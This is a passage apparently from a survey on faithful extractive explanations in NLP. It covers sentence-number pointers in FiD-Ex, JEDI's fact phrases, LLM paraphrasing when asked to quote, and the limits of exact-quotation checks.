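Majumder and colleagues' mixed system produces both extractive and abstractive rationales in one model. It matched the best task performance of its time, and its explanations and predictions were strongly associated when the researchers disturbed the model. They describe this association as necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient.

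### Pointing to sentences

A text generator can also quote its input by sentence number. WT5 wrote out each highlighted passage word by word, so it could make mistakes in copying. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) put a numbered marker before every sentence of the input and trained a similar model to output the answer followed by the numbers of the supporting sentences. A program then looks up those sentences.

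For the question "Is Sanskrit the first language of the world?", the answer is "False". To support it, the model gives the number of the sentence that places Sanskrit in the Indo-European family, so it can't misquote that sentence. FiD-Ex also splits long documents into chunks, reads them separately and combines them when it answers. It gets additional training on large question-answering datasets. Together, these changes raised word overlap with human highlights by 33.7 points on film reviews, 10 on BoolQ and between 2.4 and 3.5 on three other ERASER datasets.

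Lakhotia and colleagues say that the markers eliminate fabricated explanations. The markers do eliminate fabricated sentences, but the model can still pick a genuine sentence to defend a wrong answer. The model gives its answer first, and Lakhotia and colleagues describe such rationales as supporting evidence that helps users verify a prediction.

A quotation can be more closely connected to the answer. JEDI, the system in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025), marks the phrases that state separate facts, because facts written out by a language model may be invented and are hard to trace. It answers "contradiction" only if it judges that both the whole text and at least one marked phrase contradict the hypothesis. The phrase is therefore necessary for the answer, but JEDI's internal representation of it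 also reflects the surrounding text, so other words can influence how JEDI judges it.

### When models paraphrase instead of copying

Asking a language model to copy is simpler than building a system that points to sentences, but the model may not comply. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) gave models a search query and a Wikipedia article and asked them to copy all the relevant passages. Each prompt included six examples of correct extracts.

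GPT-4.1-mini mostly quoted the articles accurately. On one collection, 70% of its 14,574 outputs had fewer than ten characters that didn't match the article, but about 11% had at least 100. Saha and colleagues don't consider this a significant concern for their measurements, but it would matter to someone who needed every quotation to be exact.

They also mention a preliminary finding, without figures, that detailed step-by-step prompting encourages paraphrase. This is plausible because reasoning in steps often involves restating the text. If the finding holds up, a prompt that helps a model reason could make its quotations less reliable, which would be a reason to have the model output sentence numbers instead of quotations.

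Saha and colleagues match an output to the article much as ROUGE-L does, allowing gaps between matching words. This is reasonable for measuring overlap but too lenient for verifying a quotation. If a hotel review says "The room was not clean", the false quotation "The room was clean" would match perfectly. A strict check has to find the whole quotation as one unbroken string.

Text that is copied exactly may still be poorly chosen. Only about 60% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini copied was in passages that people marked as relevant. With one set of examples, Llama 3.1 8B copied more than half of the article about 81% of the time.

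### What a checked quotation guarantees

An exact check guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the source, in the same order and without gaps. The quote could still be false, mean something different in context, or fail to support the answer, and it may not have caused the prediction.

In one overdose case, the system quoted sentences about a cut straw, a loose pill and powder that looked like crushed pills, but wrongly answered that the death was not an overdose. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the predictor gave these signs too little weight compared with the family's denial of drug use. They may be right, but we can't confirm it from the quotations because the predictor also read the rest of the report. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor would at least have seen only the quoted sentences.

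A correct answer with good quotations can also mislead, as "smelled of damp" did in the hotel example. If the predictor had learned to answer yes whenever a report names a certain shelter, the system might still quote an exact, relevant sentence about a syringe, even though the answer came from the shelter's name.

Comparing predictors with and without quotations shows that quotations improve accuracy on average, but not which sentence determined the answer for a particular death. An examiner could test this by deleting the sentence about the syringe from both the report and the quotations and running the predictor again, then doing the same with the shelter's name. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves a readable report, which weakens the objection that deletion tests give the predictor inputs unlike those it was trained on.
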